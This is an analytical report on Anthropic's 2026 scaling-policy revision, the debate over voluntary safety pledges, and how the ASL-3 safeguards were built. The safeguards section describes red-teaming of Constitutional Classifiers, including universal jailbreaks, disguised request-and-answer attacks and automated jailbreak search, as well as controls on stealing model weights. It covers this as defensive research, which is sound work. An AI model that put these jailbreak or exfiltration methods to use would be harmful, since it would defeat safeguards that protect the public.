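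By 2026 Anthropic had a pause pledge that it did not think it should keep if rivals carried on regardless. Williams and Freund compare three things it could have done:

- Keep the pledge, and pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic would then fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the pledge but use the escape clause when the time came. The clause assumed that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. The company would therefore have a reason to argue that its own contribution was small even when it wasn't.
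- Drop the pledge openly, explain why and introduce other measures, such as Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the pledge, because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep up a commitment it won't follow in practice. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying the change closely, particularly because they thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap added a lot and helped make up for the lost pledge. They were also less worried than some others about losing it, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional.

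Karnofsky adds two practical arguments against keeping the pledge until the last moment. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for what they could do and another for what the policy required. And if Anthropic had used the clause only when the pledge was about to restrict what it could do, other companies would have learned that they could scrap a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Even Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should answer for breaking its word, agrees that the old policy was unworkable. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the company should never have published it.

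Williams and Freund's preference depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause. If there was a fair chance of a pause, dropping the pledge gave up something valuable. They concede that the pledge meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more harm to Anthropic's reputation, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to the public. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway.

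Another commenter on Karnofsky's essay objects to judging a pause by whether it would help at the time. The commenter compares the pledge to nuclear deterrence, where retaliating after an attack may do no good but a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. Similarly, a company that would certainly pause might have discouraged others from racing. But deterrence works because retaliation hurts the attacker, and a pause would not necessarily hurt a rival. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. A pledge to pause might still influence a rival that was worried about the danger, though such a rival would need less deterring.

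### What an achievable promise leaves out

A company can meet every goal it has set and still be dangerous. For example, it could deliver the better security it promised and still lose its model weights to a foreign government, because it was never able to keep governments out. Karnofsky accepts that neither Anthropic's old policy nor its new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. The new policy therefore has a separate list of what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do. That list now includes SL4 security, which Anthropic no longer promises to achieve alone.

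Aysja replied to Karnofsky that removing the penalty removes only one of the company's motives for understating the risk, because it still wants to sell its models. As the models become more powerful, Aysja argued, the conflict between sales and safety will grow, with no promise to pause to restrain the company. Karnofsky answered that a stricter commitment isn't necessarily less reckless. He believes the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide, and that this may sometimes require something other than slowing down.

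He also hopes that achievable promises will lead to better laws, because he has found policymakers much more willing to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz counters that if lawmakers follow companies' example, a company that withdraws a commitment makes it harder for them to impose it on everyone. Both can be right. If lawmakers tend to require what companies already do, that is a reason to prefer a promise companies are keeping over one that exists only on paper, but it is no reason to prefer an easy promise to a harder one they could also keep.

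Each company judges for itself what it can achieve. When Anthropic wrote its Roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was doable. They probably know better than anyone, but they also have a reason to choose goals they can comfortably meet. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Anthropic's policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions.

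Karnofsky relies on milder pressures. If Anthropic misses a goal, the company will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed and the staff responsible may get worse performance reviews. Under the policy, Anthropic will strive to avoid making a goal easier simply because the company couldn't meet it. Karnofsky admits that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing. Mowshowitz thinks that published aspirations make a company substantially more likely to act, but do little to constrain one that has decided not to act.

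An achievable promise can still be strict. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. It could do any of these with little difficulty, whatever its rivals did and however ambiguous its tests were. Karnofsky's experience with ASL-4 is a good reason to choose goals that a company can reach, but a weaker reason to leave the company free to drop them.

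Rivals, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may also copy only the parts of the change that suit them. Williams and Freund worry that some will cite Anthropic's reasoning to weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without publishing anything like a Risk Report or a Roadmap. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe such a policy would have made any leading company pause for long. He hopes others will adopt the new documents, and that outsiders will then compare them and shame the companies whose versions are poor. He acknowledges that the pressure this creates will depend on how worried people are about AI.

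## The case that voluntary promises do not bind, early or late

Sceptics of voluntary promises share Karnofsky's doubt that a company would pause for long because of its own policy. They think timing therefore matters much less, because a company that can drop a promise once it becomes burdensome will do so whether it made the promise before or after it had the means to keep it. They care about whether anyone outside the company can make it keep the promise.

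### Pressure from investors

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes the prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and thinks it has proved correct. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

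Hermle and Leicht start from the cost of training a leading model, which runs to billions of dollars. To pay for this, a company needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who must justify the expense to their own shareholders. These funders will be reluctant to support a company that might finish a model and then decline to sell it, and they can move to a rival if it does. So even founders who care a great deal about safety must act much like those of any other business, or they will soon stop running a leading AI company.

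Hermle and Leicht's main example was OpenAI. When its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power but had no seat on the board. They also pointed out that Meta had published no safety framework and did not seem to have suffered politically or commercially, which counts against the idea that embarrassment keeps companies honest. But Meta had already promised at Seoul to publish one, and later did, so governments had more influence than this example suggests.

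Hermle and Leicht deserve some credit for publishing their prediction 19 months before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, but it is less clear that they were right about the cause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky gave a similar reason. Neither account shows that investors demanded the change. Pressure from rivals and pressure from investors are related, since investors tend to leave a company that falls behind, but they call for different remedies. A company could reduce pressure from investors by choosing more patient ones, but it can't do much about its rivals unless the same rule applies to them.

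Investors also have reasons to want some safety work, since customers prefer reliable products and a serious accident could cost a company more than a delay would. Hermle and Leicht accept this, but their argument applies to promises that cost a company more than it gets back, which include most promises to pause.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Habryka, the LessWrong head who had doubted Anthropic's security promises, argues that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. He compares this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then invokes a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and shares them. The users would still feel cheated, even though the clause was there all along.

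Habryka acknowledges that Anthropic's policy always allowed for revisions, but he objects to how its employees described it. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 one employee, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. After Anthropic removed those conditions, Hubinger said he had been defending the clarity of the text, not claiming that it would never change. The distinction is real, but it supports Habryka's point, because a policy can clearly state when a company will pause and still be a poor guide to whether it will.

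Mowshowitz reports a similar exchange about the new policy. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the revision as an attempt to learn which firm commitments would have the most influence now that the political outlook was worse. Habryka answered that a company can't learn this by making firm commitments, because "It's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around". Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to describe its intentions and stop using "committed" for things it may later change.

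Taken literally, Habryka's argument would rule out many ordinary commitments. People can break contracts and parliaments can repeal laws, yet both restrain people because getting out of them is difficult or damaging. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic's old promises had some force because people would be angry if the company broke them, and he regrets that Anthropic has given that up. On this view, how firmly a voluntary promise binds a company depends on how difficult or damaging it would be to get out of.

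### An invented example

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until a certain safeguard is ready. The model is finished but the safeguard isn't.

The company can keep its promise and delay the release, which will cost it $900 million in lost sales. It can openly break the promise and release the model, which will cost it $500 million through damage to its reputation. Or it can amend the promise before releasing the model, which will cost only $100 million, because some people will accept its reasons and give it credit for being frank. Even Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing its change in advance. If the company cares only about money, it will amend the promise.

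If the safeguard already exists, keeping the promise costs $50 million, mostly for running the safeguard and dealing with customers who dislike it. That is less than the cost of amending, so the company keeps its promise.

| Situation | Keep | Break openly | Amend | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $900m | $500m | $100m | Amends |
| Safeguard exists | $50m | $500m | $100m | Keeps |
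| No safeguard, amending made harder | $900m | $500m | $600m | Breaks openly |
| No safeguard, amending and breaking both made harder | $900m | $1,000m | $1,000m | Keeps |

The promise has some effect even when the safeguard exists, because without the promise the company could save $50 million by leaving the safeguard switched off, but it does not make the company accept a long delay.

Now suppose an outside body has to approve any amendment, and getting its approval costs the company $600 million in time and concessions. The company won't amend, but it won't wait for the safeguard either, because openly breaking the promise is now cheapest. To make the company wait, the outside body must raise the cost of amending and the cost of breaking the promise to more than $900 million each.

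Punishing only open breaches would not help. If breaking the promise brought a $2 billion fine but amending it still cost $100 million, the company would amend it just as before. California's SB 53 partly shares this weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can change the framework and must then publish the new version.

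The same figures can be used to measure how strongly a promise encourages a company to prepare. If amending costs $100 million, having the safeguard ready saves the company $50 million later, so it will spend up to $50 million on building the safeguard. If amending costs $600 million, a company without the safeguard faces a loss of $500 million, so it will spend up to $450 million on building one. If amending and breaking both cost $1 billion, it will spend up to $850 million. An outside body can therefore make an early promise a much stronger incentive to prepare, even if that body isn't strict enough to make an unprepared company wait.

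The example leaves out people who care about the promise for its own sake. Some employees might resign if the company amended it, and some executives might accept a loss because they had given their word. Karnofsky has come to think that companies do good things under these policies largely because some of their staff believe in the policies. The example also treats the choice as if it happened once. If a company keeps amending its promises, people may stop believing new ones, or they may get used to the amendments and stop objecting, which would make each amendment easier than the last.

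It also counts only the company's costs. If the safeguard would prevent billions of dollars' worth of harm to other people, amending the promise is a bad outcome, even though it suits the company. The company is right to amend rather than accept a $900 million delay if the safeguard is nearly useless, but a company that judges this for itself has an obvious reason to conclude that it is.

### Companies that grade themselves

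Gallagher's main complaint is that AI companies decide what counts as dangerous, test their own models and then judge whether they have followed their own rules. The Midas Project says it has found Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI evading, ignoring or changing those rules when they got in the way of a release. Gallagher doesn't think this requires negligent people, because a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance will probably conclude that it has complied.

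Making the companies' promises legally binding, which is the simplest remedy, would give them a reason to promise less. In the invented example, a company facing a billion-dollar penalty for amending or breaking its promise would be unwise to mention a safeguard it didn't have. Gallagher says that Anthropic used a separate and much thinner document than its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with California's law, and expects rules that companies write for themselves to drift towards the weakest version.

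Supporters of achievable promises want companies to promise less, so they might not mind this much. But they also want promises hard enough to make a company improve, and a company trying to limit its legal exposure has little reason to make those.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Gallagher wants somebody else to write the standards, and takes financial accounting as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to public companies, so the companies don't write their own.

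In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark address two problems with regulating AI. Legislatures find it hard to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, but if they leave the job to industry, private companies end up making value judgements that belong to the public. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI developers would have to pay one of these regulators to oversee them.

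Walker (2026) sets out a milder proposal from Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. An independent organisation, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify audits. The audits would be voluntary, so a sceptic would ask what happens to a company that declines one.

Other proposals focus on the auditors. Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act, an American bill that would have outside experts assess companies' safety frameworks. According to the article, most of the expertise is now inside the companies, and the bill would create a market for the same skills elsewhere. Williams and Freund hoped a firm promise to hire auditors would have the same effect, but a law would create demand from every company it covered.

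Auditors can be too close to the companies they check. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to schemes in which private bodies compete for developers' business, and would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to be strict. Insurance would probably work better for common accidents than for catastrophes, because insurers usually set prices from past losses and there have been no AI catastrophes. A large enough disaster could also bankrupt the insurer, and any losses beyond that point give it no further reason to be strict.

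Brookings, an American research institute, describes a stricter approach in which every frontier model would need a government licence. Approved auditors would first check the model against standards set by a neutral technical agency. Illinois has already passed the first law requiring yearly outside audits. A licence is a strong remedy because a company can't obtain one by rewriting its own promise.

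Hermle and Leicht would also prefer lawmakers to start afresh. They argue that a legislature that begins with the companies' own policies will mostly consider measures that the companies thought of and can accept, and may get the impression that the companies have the problem under control. This directly challenges METR's hope that early frameworks would give regulators something tested to build on. But the companies have knowledge that lawmakers need, and officials who ignored the frameworks would still have to get much of it from the companies.

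### Replies to the sceptics

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that officials can write good technical standards yet. Gallagher reports that Ball thinks SB 53 may be better for not prescribing any, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards would be best. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026, Ball warned that a standard the administration produced the next day might be irrelevant by September. Delay is also expensive, because companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and each week spent waiting for approval uses up a significant part of that time.

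AEI, another American think tank, likewise suspects that the federal government lacks the staff to evaluate the most advanced models as quickly and expertly as it needs to. So a government can have the same problem as the companies and announce a requirement before anyone can carry it out.

Ball's alternative, as SmarterX summarises it, is for the government to certify independent auditors, who would check each company against its own published framework. Companies would no longer judge their own compliance, but they would still write the standards. Gallagher accepts that officials probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but thinks an audit is of little use if the standards lack substance. An expert body like the accounting board could write better ones, but no such body exists for AI, and setting one up might take years.

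An essay in The Dispatch raises a different objection, that private governance could make governments less capable because officials have less reason to keep up with the technology if private bodies do the work. The approach also depends on companies fearing lawsuits enough to accept private oversight in return for protection from them. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht is more sympathetic. Leicht agrees with Ball's general vision of letting markets drive AI development, but sees limits where AI becomes transformative or governments treat it as a national security matter.

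Ball's doubts apply more to rules about safeguards than to rules about amendments. Officials who don't know how to test a model for dangerous biology could still require a company to give six months' notice before weakening its framework. They would sometimes struggle to tell a weaker framework from a better one, and a notice period would delay some useful corrections. But it would make a promise harder to amend, and the government wouldn't need to know what the promise should be.

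Karnofsky replies that even mild pressure changes what companies do. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Since then, staff have often had to decide whether to change the filters or exempt a customer from them. Karnofsky says people frequently point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He thinks this discourages them from increasing the risk but leaves them free to make a change when there is a good reason.

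This evidence comes from an interested party, but it is quite plausible, and the sceptics' argument doesn't rule it out. Having to explain a small decision, such as exempting a customer from a filter, may well be enough to change it. Delaying a major model is a very large decision, and soft pressure could improve hundreds of small decisions but still fail to secure a delay when it matters most.

A company might also find a promise harder to drop than its text suggests. The teams and procedures it has created to carry out a policy tend to continue out of habit. If it has used its safety practices to win customers or investors, abandoning them could expose it to claims that it misled people. These pressures make a promise harder to amend, but probably not enough to deter a company that would otherwise face a long delay to a leading model.

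### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead people to expect different things, and their disagreements come down to four questions:

- **Do early promises build capacity?** People who favour publishing first think a company will build safeguards because it has promised them. Karnofsky now expects this mainly when the goal is within reach. Sceptics suspect that companies build what they would have built anyway for commercial reasons, so it isn't enough to show that a safeguard followed a promise.
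- **What do companies do when the capacity is missing?** If the early case is right, they should work harder and, if necessary, wait. Karnofsky's experience suggests that they will feel pressure to conclude that their models aren't dangerous yet. The sceptics expect them to rewrite the promise.
- **Is a lapsed promise worse than none?** Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's reversal has made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Habryka says that people made plans on the strength of promises the company couldn't keep. Against this, a company that fails to reach a goal may keep the staff and safeguards it acquired while trying.
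- **Does publication help outsiders and lawmakers even when the promise fails?** Critics could show what Anthropic had removed because the old text was public, and lawmakers have borrowed from the frameworks. Hermle and Leicht fear that lawmakers will borrow too much and be reassured too easily.

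## Whether published goals led companies to build safeguards

Anthropic promised its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023, before it knew how to build some of them, and activated them on 22 May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. If published goals lead companies to build safeguards, the effect should be visible in this case, because few safety promises by AI companies have left such a full public record. Anthropic has published technical papers, test results and an explanation of why it thought it had met its own standard, and Karnofsky has described the work as an insider.

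The promise covered safeguards against misuse by people using the model through Anthropic's products (deployment) and against theft of the model's weights (security). Anthropic came closer to keeping the deployment part.

### How robust is robust?

The standard that Anthropic had to meet in 2025 was less absolute than Amodei's promise at the British summit that an ASL-3 model would never give out dangerous information. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities. To show this, it had to:

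- work out how someone might misuse the model
- build several layers of defence
- have testers attack them, and show that people with realistic resources were very unlikely to get consistent help
- find and repair breaches promptly
- say in advance what evidence would show that the system was working, and look for it
- set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted version
- cover copies of the model that run on other companies' platforms

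None of these criteria is numerical, so Anthropic had to decide how much protection was enough. It explains its choice in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), conceding that the standard has several reasonable readings. It took the standard to require significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon. It rejected stricter readings, such as one that required safeguards to work every time, because it thought the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

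Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a subject. It expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that worked once would be little help. The company predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Anthropic reached a much easier goal than the "never" that Amodei, its chief executive, had announced. The result was still a large improvement, because universal jailbreaks for most AI models were then easy to find and use.

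### Constitutional Classifiers

The main new safeguard was a set of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers begin with a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample questions and answers, some translated or reworded to resemble known jailbreaks, and researchers train the classifiers on these samples. In the original design, one classifier read the user's question, and another read the answer as the main model wrote it and could stop the answer partway through. If a new danger appears, researchers can change the rules and generate new samples.

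In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic could not have put it in a product.

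The researchers then built a more practical version and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on it. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals could be chance in a sample of 5,000.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get past its safeguards. Over a week, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours.

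The system that Anthropic released in May was different again, with smaller classifiers that had to make fewer wrongful refusals and at first covered only biological weapons. The company warned that they might be less robust than the classifiers people had attacked. Anthropic tested them on attacks that had worked against an early version, and they stopped 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This is good evidence that they stop old attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

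Anthropic relied partly on quick repairs to deal with new attacks. In one experiment, it retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, but deploying it could take days.

Anthropic kept improving the filters after activating them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could beat the original design by disguising a request and its answer so that neither looked suspicious alone. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save money, the newest system uses signals from inside the main model to check every conversation with very little compute, and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The table compares the two generations, using figures from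 the paper and from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First generation | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The savings are well established, since the refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic. The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the old rate they would have found about four on average, but would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest system, though experts outside the programme found some for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

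Anthropic can also make the filters stricter, but this blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. It did this with Claude Fable 5, choosing a larger safety margin than for earlier models, and later relaxed the margin somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced how often biology questions made the system switch to a weaker model by about 85%.

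### Getting the filters into the product

Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the Responsible Scaling Policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. But he gives the policy more credit for the work done outside the research team. Engineers had to update the live product each time the researchers changed the classifiers. Other staff had to decide which customers deserved exemptions and make sure the companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers.

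Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the filters and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky, who reported to that officer, believes the company's models would not have become so hard to jailbreak without something very much like the Responsible Scaling Policy.

He is much less sure that the result was worth the effort. Anthropic's models became highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few subjects, and he wonders whether moderate resistance on many subjects would have been better.

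### Security and the limits on outgoing data

The security part of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The requirement did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, most of which followed established practice at other security-conscious companies. The most unusual were egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that store model weights.

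These controls rely on model weights being very large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief who can send out a gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. At a megabyte a second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. Even an intruder who had taken over much of the network would face the same limit on sending data out. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this helped it detect other problems.

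When Anthropic activated ASL-3, the controls were still "preliminary". The company expected the limits to become low enough over time to make theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. Anthropic had not named this control in the standard, so it hadn't broken a promise. It had also anticipated in the standard that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and it reached 5.2% by counting people in "security-adjacent roles".

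Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to build up its security faster, which he considers good. He regards the egress controls as a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic concentrated on protecting the weights and put too little into "unsexy" security work, meaning many small improvements that would protect the company against a wide range of attacks. He accepts some of the blame because he had emphasised the weights himself.

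### The footnote of 14 May 2025

Until version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to protect its model weights from almost all its own employees. The company published that version, which it called a minor revision, eight days before activating ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard by changing a footnote about insiders.

Under the new footnote, Anthropic had to guard only against "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and fell outside the standard. The label is misleading because it depends on access rather than skill, so even an unskilled thief with access counts as sophisticated.

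In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) welcomed the new protections but objected to Anthropic "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could comply. Greenblatt also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access or exactly which systems it meant. If most of its technical staff can request access, the exemption covers most of the people best placed to steal a model.

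Anthropic maintained that few employees could steal a model. Its staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security required stopping even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that requirement unrealistic, and he thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without the egress controls. In his view, the new footnote settled the disagreement in favour of the standard the company could meet.

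Anthropic describes activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, since it had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need it. But its policy required the higher standard for any model that it couldn't show to be well below the threshold, and it could not show this for Opus 4. Under the old footnote, Anthropic would have had to argue that it could stop a dishonest engineer with legitimate access, or delay the model. It changed the footnote instead, as sceptics of voluntary promises would expect. But it published the change in advance with a marked-up copy of the policy, and it left the requirements about outside attackers unchanged.

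### Would Anthropic have built them anyway?

Karnofsky is the main source for the claim that the policy caused the safeguards. He is not neutral, since he helped to invent such policies, but he also led the work of replacing this one and is frank about its failures, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. Anthropic also says, in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards.

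In January 2025, before the argument over the policy's future, Sharma and colleagues stated in a footnote that they had done their research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. This makes it less likely that the company invented the connection afterwards. We can't tell from the footnote whether the same researchers would have worked on jailbreaks without a policy, but some of them probably would have, since many of the company's employees worry about misuse.

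Commercial motives seem a poor explanation for the first filters, which made the model more expensive to run and annoyed some legitimate customers. Few buyers would choose Claude because it refuses to help with biological weapons. Fear of being blamed for an attack is a better alternative explanation, because it would give any leading AI company a reason to build filters, whatever it had promised.

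OpenAI did build safeguards. In April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with an automated monitor for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk in OpenAI's safety framework. One model picked out conversations about biology and a second judged whether they were dangerous. OpenAI's reasoning was similar to Anthropic's. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but it chose to be cautious.

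Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI shows that a company could build such safeguards without Anthropic's policy, but not whether it would build them without any published policy, because OpenAI had also promised safeguards at a stated threshold. Both companies were also responding to the same change, since their models were getting better at biology at about the same time. A fairer test would need an equally advanced developer that had published no threshold, but by 2025 nearly all the leading Western developers had published one.

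The policy most plausibly made a difference in the routine work that Karnofsky describes. Without it, researchers who cared about jailbreaks might still have invented the classifiers, but they would have found it harder to get every product team and outside platform to run them, particularly while the classifiers added nearly a quarter to computing costs.

Anthropic kept the filters once it had them, even though it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits it to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. By then the newest classifiers cost so little to run that the promise had become cheap to keep.

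### The Roadmap's first results

The Frontier Safety Roadmap offers a more direct test of Karnofsky's advice to set ambitious but achievable goals. Anthropic published eight dated goals in February 2026 and has logged its progress and every change since. The table gives the results up to the 19 October update, as recorded in Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Result |
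|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Complete an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
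| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Pending |

Anthropic met three of the four goals that fell due by October, more or less on time, which is a good record. Those three goals were to start some projects, write a report and publish proposals, and the company had said in advance that it was highly confident about the projects and the report. Meeting such goals does little to show whether a public target can make a company do something difficult.

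The jailbreak-finding goal is better evidence. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it, because it depended on research that might fail. The company had also set a fairly clear test, which required an internal method to match or exceed everything its bug bounty participants could find. It built an automated system and compared its results with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human testers had weeks or months.

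Anthropic judged this result itself and has yet to publish the details. The result is also slightly worrying because if Anthropic can automate the search for jailbreaks, a well-equipped attacker may be able to do the same, and estimates based on how many hours a human needs to find one will become less reassuring. Anthropic set the goal partly to stay ahead of attackers with large teams.

Anthropic had also been only moderately confident about much of its goal for Claude's constitution, the published document that describes how the model should behave, which is separate from the rules for the classifiers. The company kept the constitution public and checked its models against it. It also tested its own methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely reviewing samples of training data because the reviews found nothing that existing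 checks had missed. It then retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals were useful.

Dropping a review that found nothing is easy to defend. Doing fewer tests than Anthropic planned and then retiring the goal comes closer to weakening a goal because the company couldn't meet it, which Anthropic has said it will strive to avoid. It had already loosened one part in July, when it changed the deadline for publishing changes to the constitution from within 90 days of making them internally to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them.

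Anthropic also postponed part of one of its two moonshots, a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. The first phase was due in May, but Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on the wide-ranging security improvements, the kind of unglamorous work that Karnofsky thought the old policy had displaced. A company that is free to move its deadlines can correct a mistake like that, but it can also put off anything hard.

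When Anthropic announced the delay, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little work into the plan's physical security measures. Working towards a distant goal on a small scale seems to have given the company a better idea of what it could achieve, which it could not have learned by waiting.

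The data retention report led to a larger project, but Anthropic decided not to set a public deadline for it, explaining that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". If that is right, Anthropic can sometimes organise major safety work without a published goal, and some of its published goals may describe work it would have done anyway.

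## How many pledges were kept, and which were missed

The ASL-3 safeguards were one promise by a company that keeps unusually full public records. AI companies have made many others since 2023, and nobody can say exactly what share they kept. Researchers have instead scored the companies using their disclosures, the contents of their safety frameworks and outside experts' ratings. Most of the scores are low, but a company can score low without having broken a promise.

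### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

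The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%).

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits its results for individual companies. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to find flaws, usually through bug bounties, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing safety information privately with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

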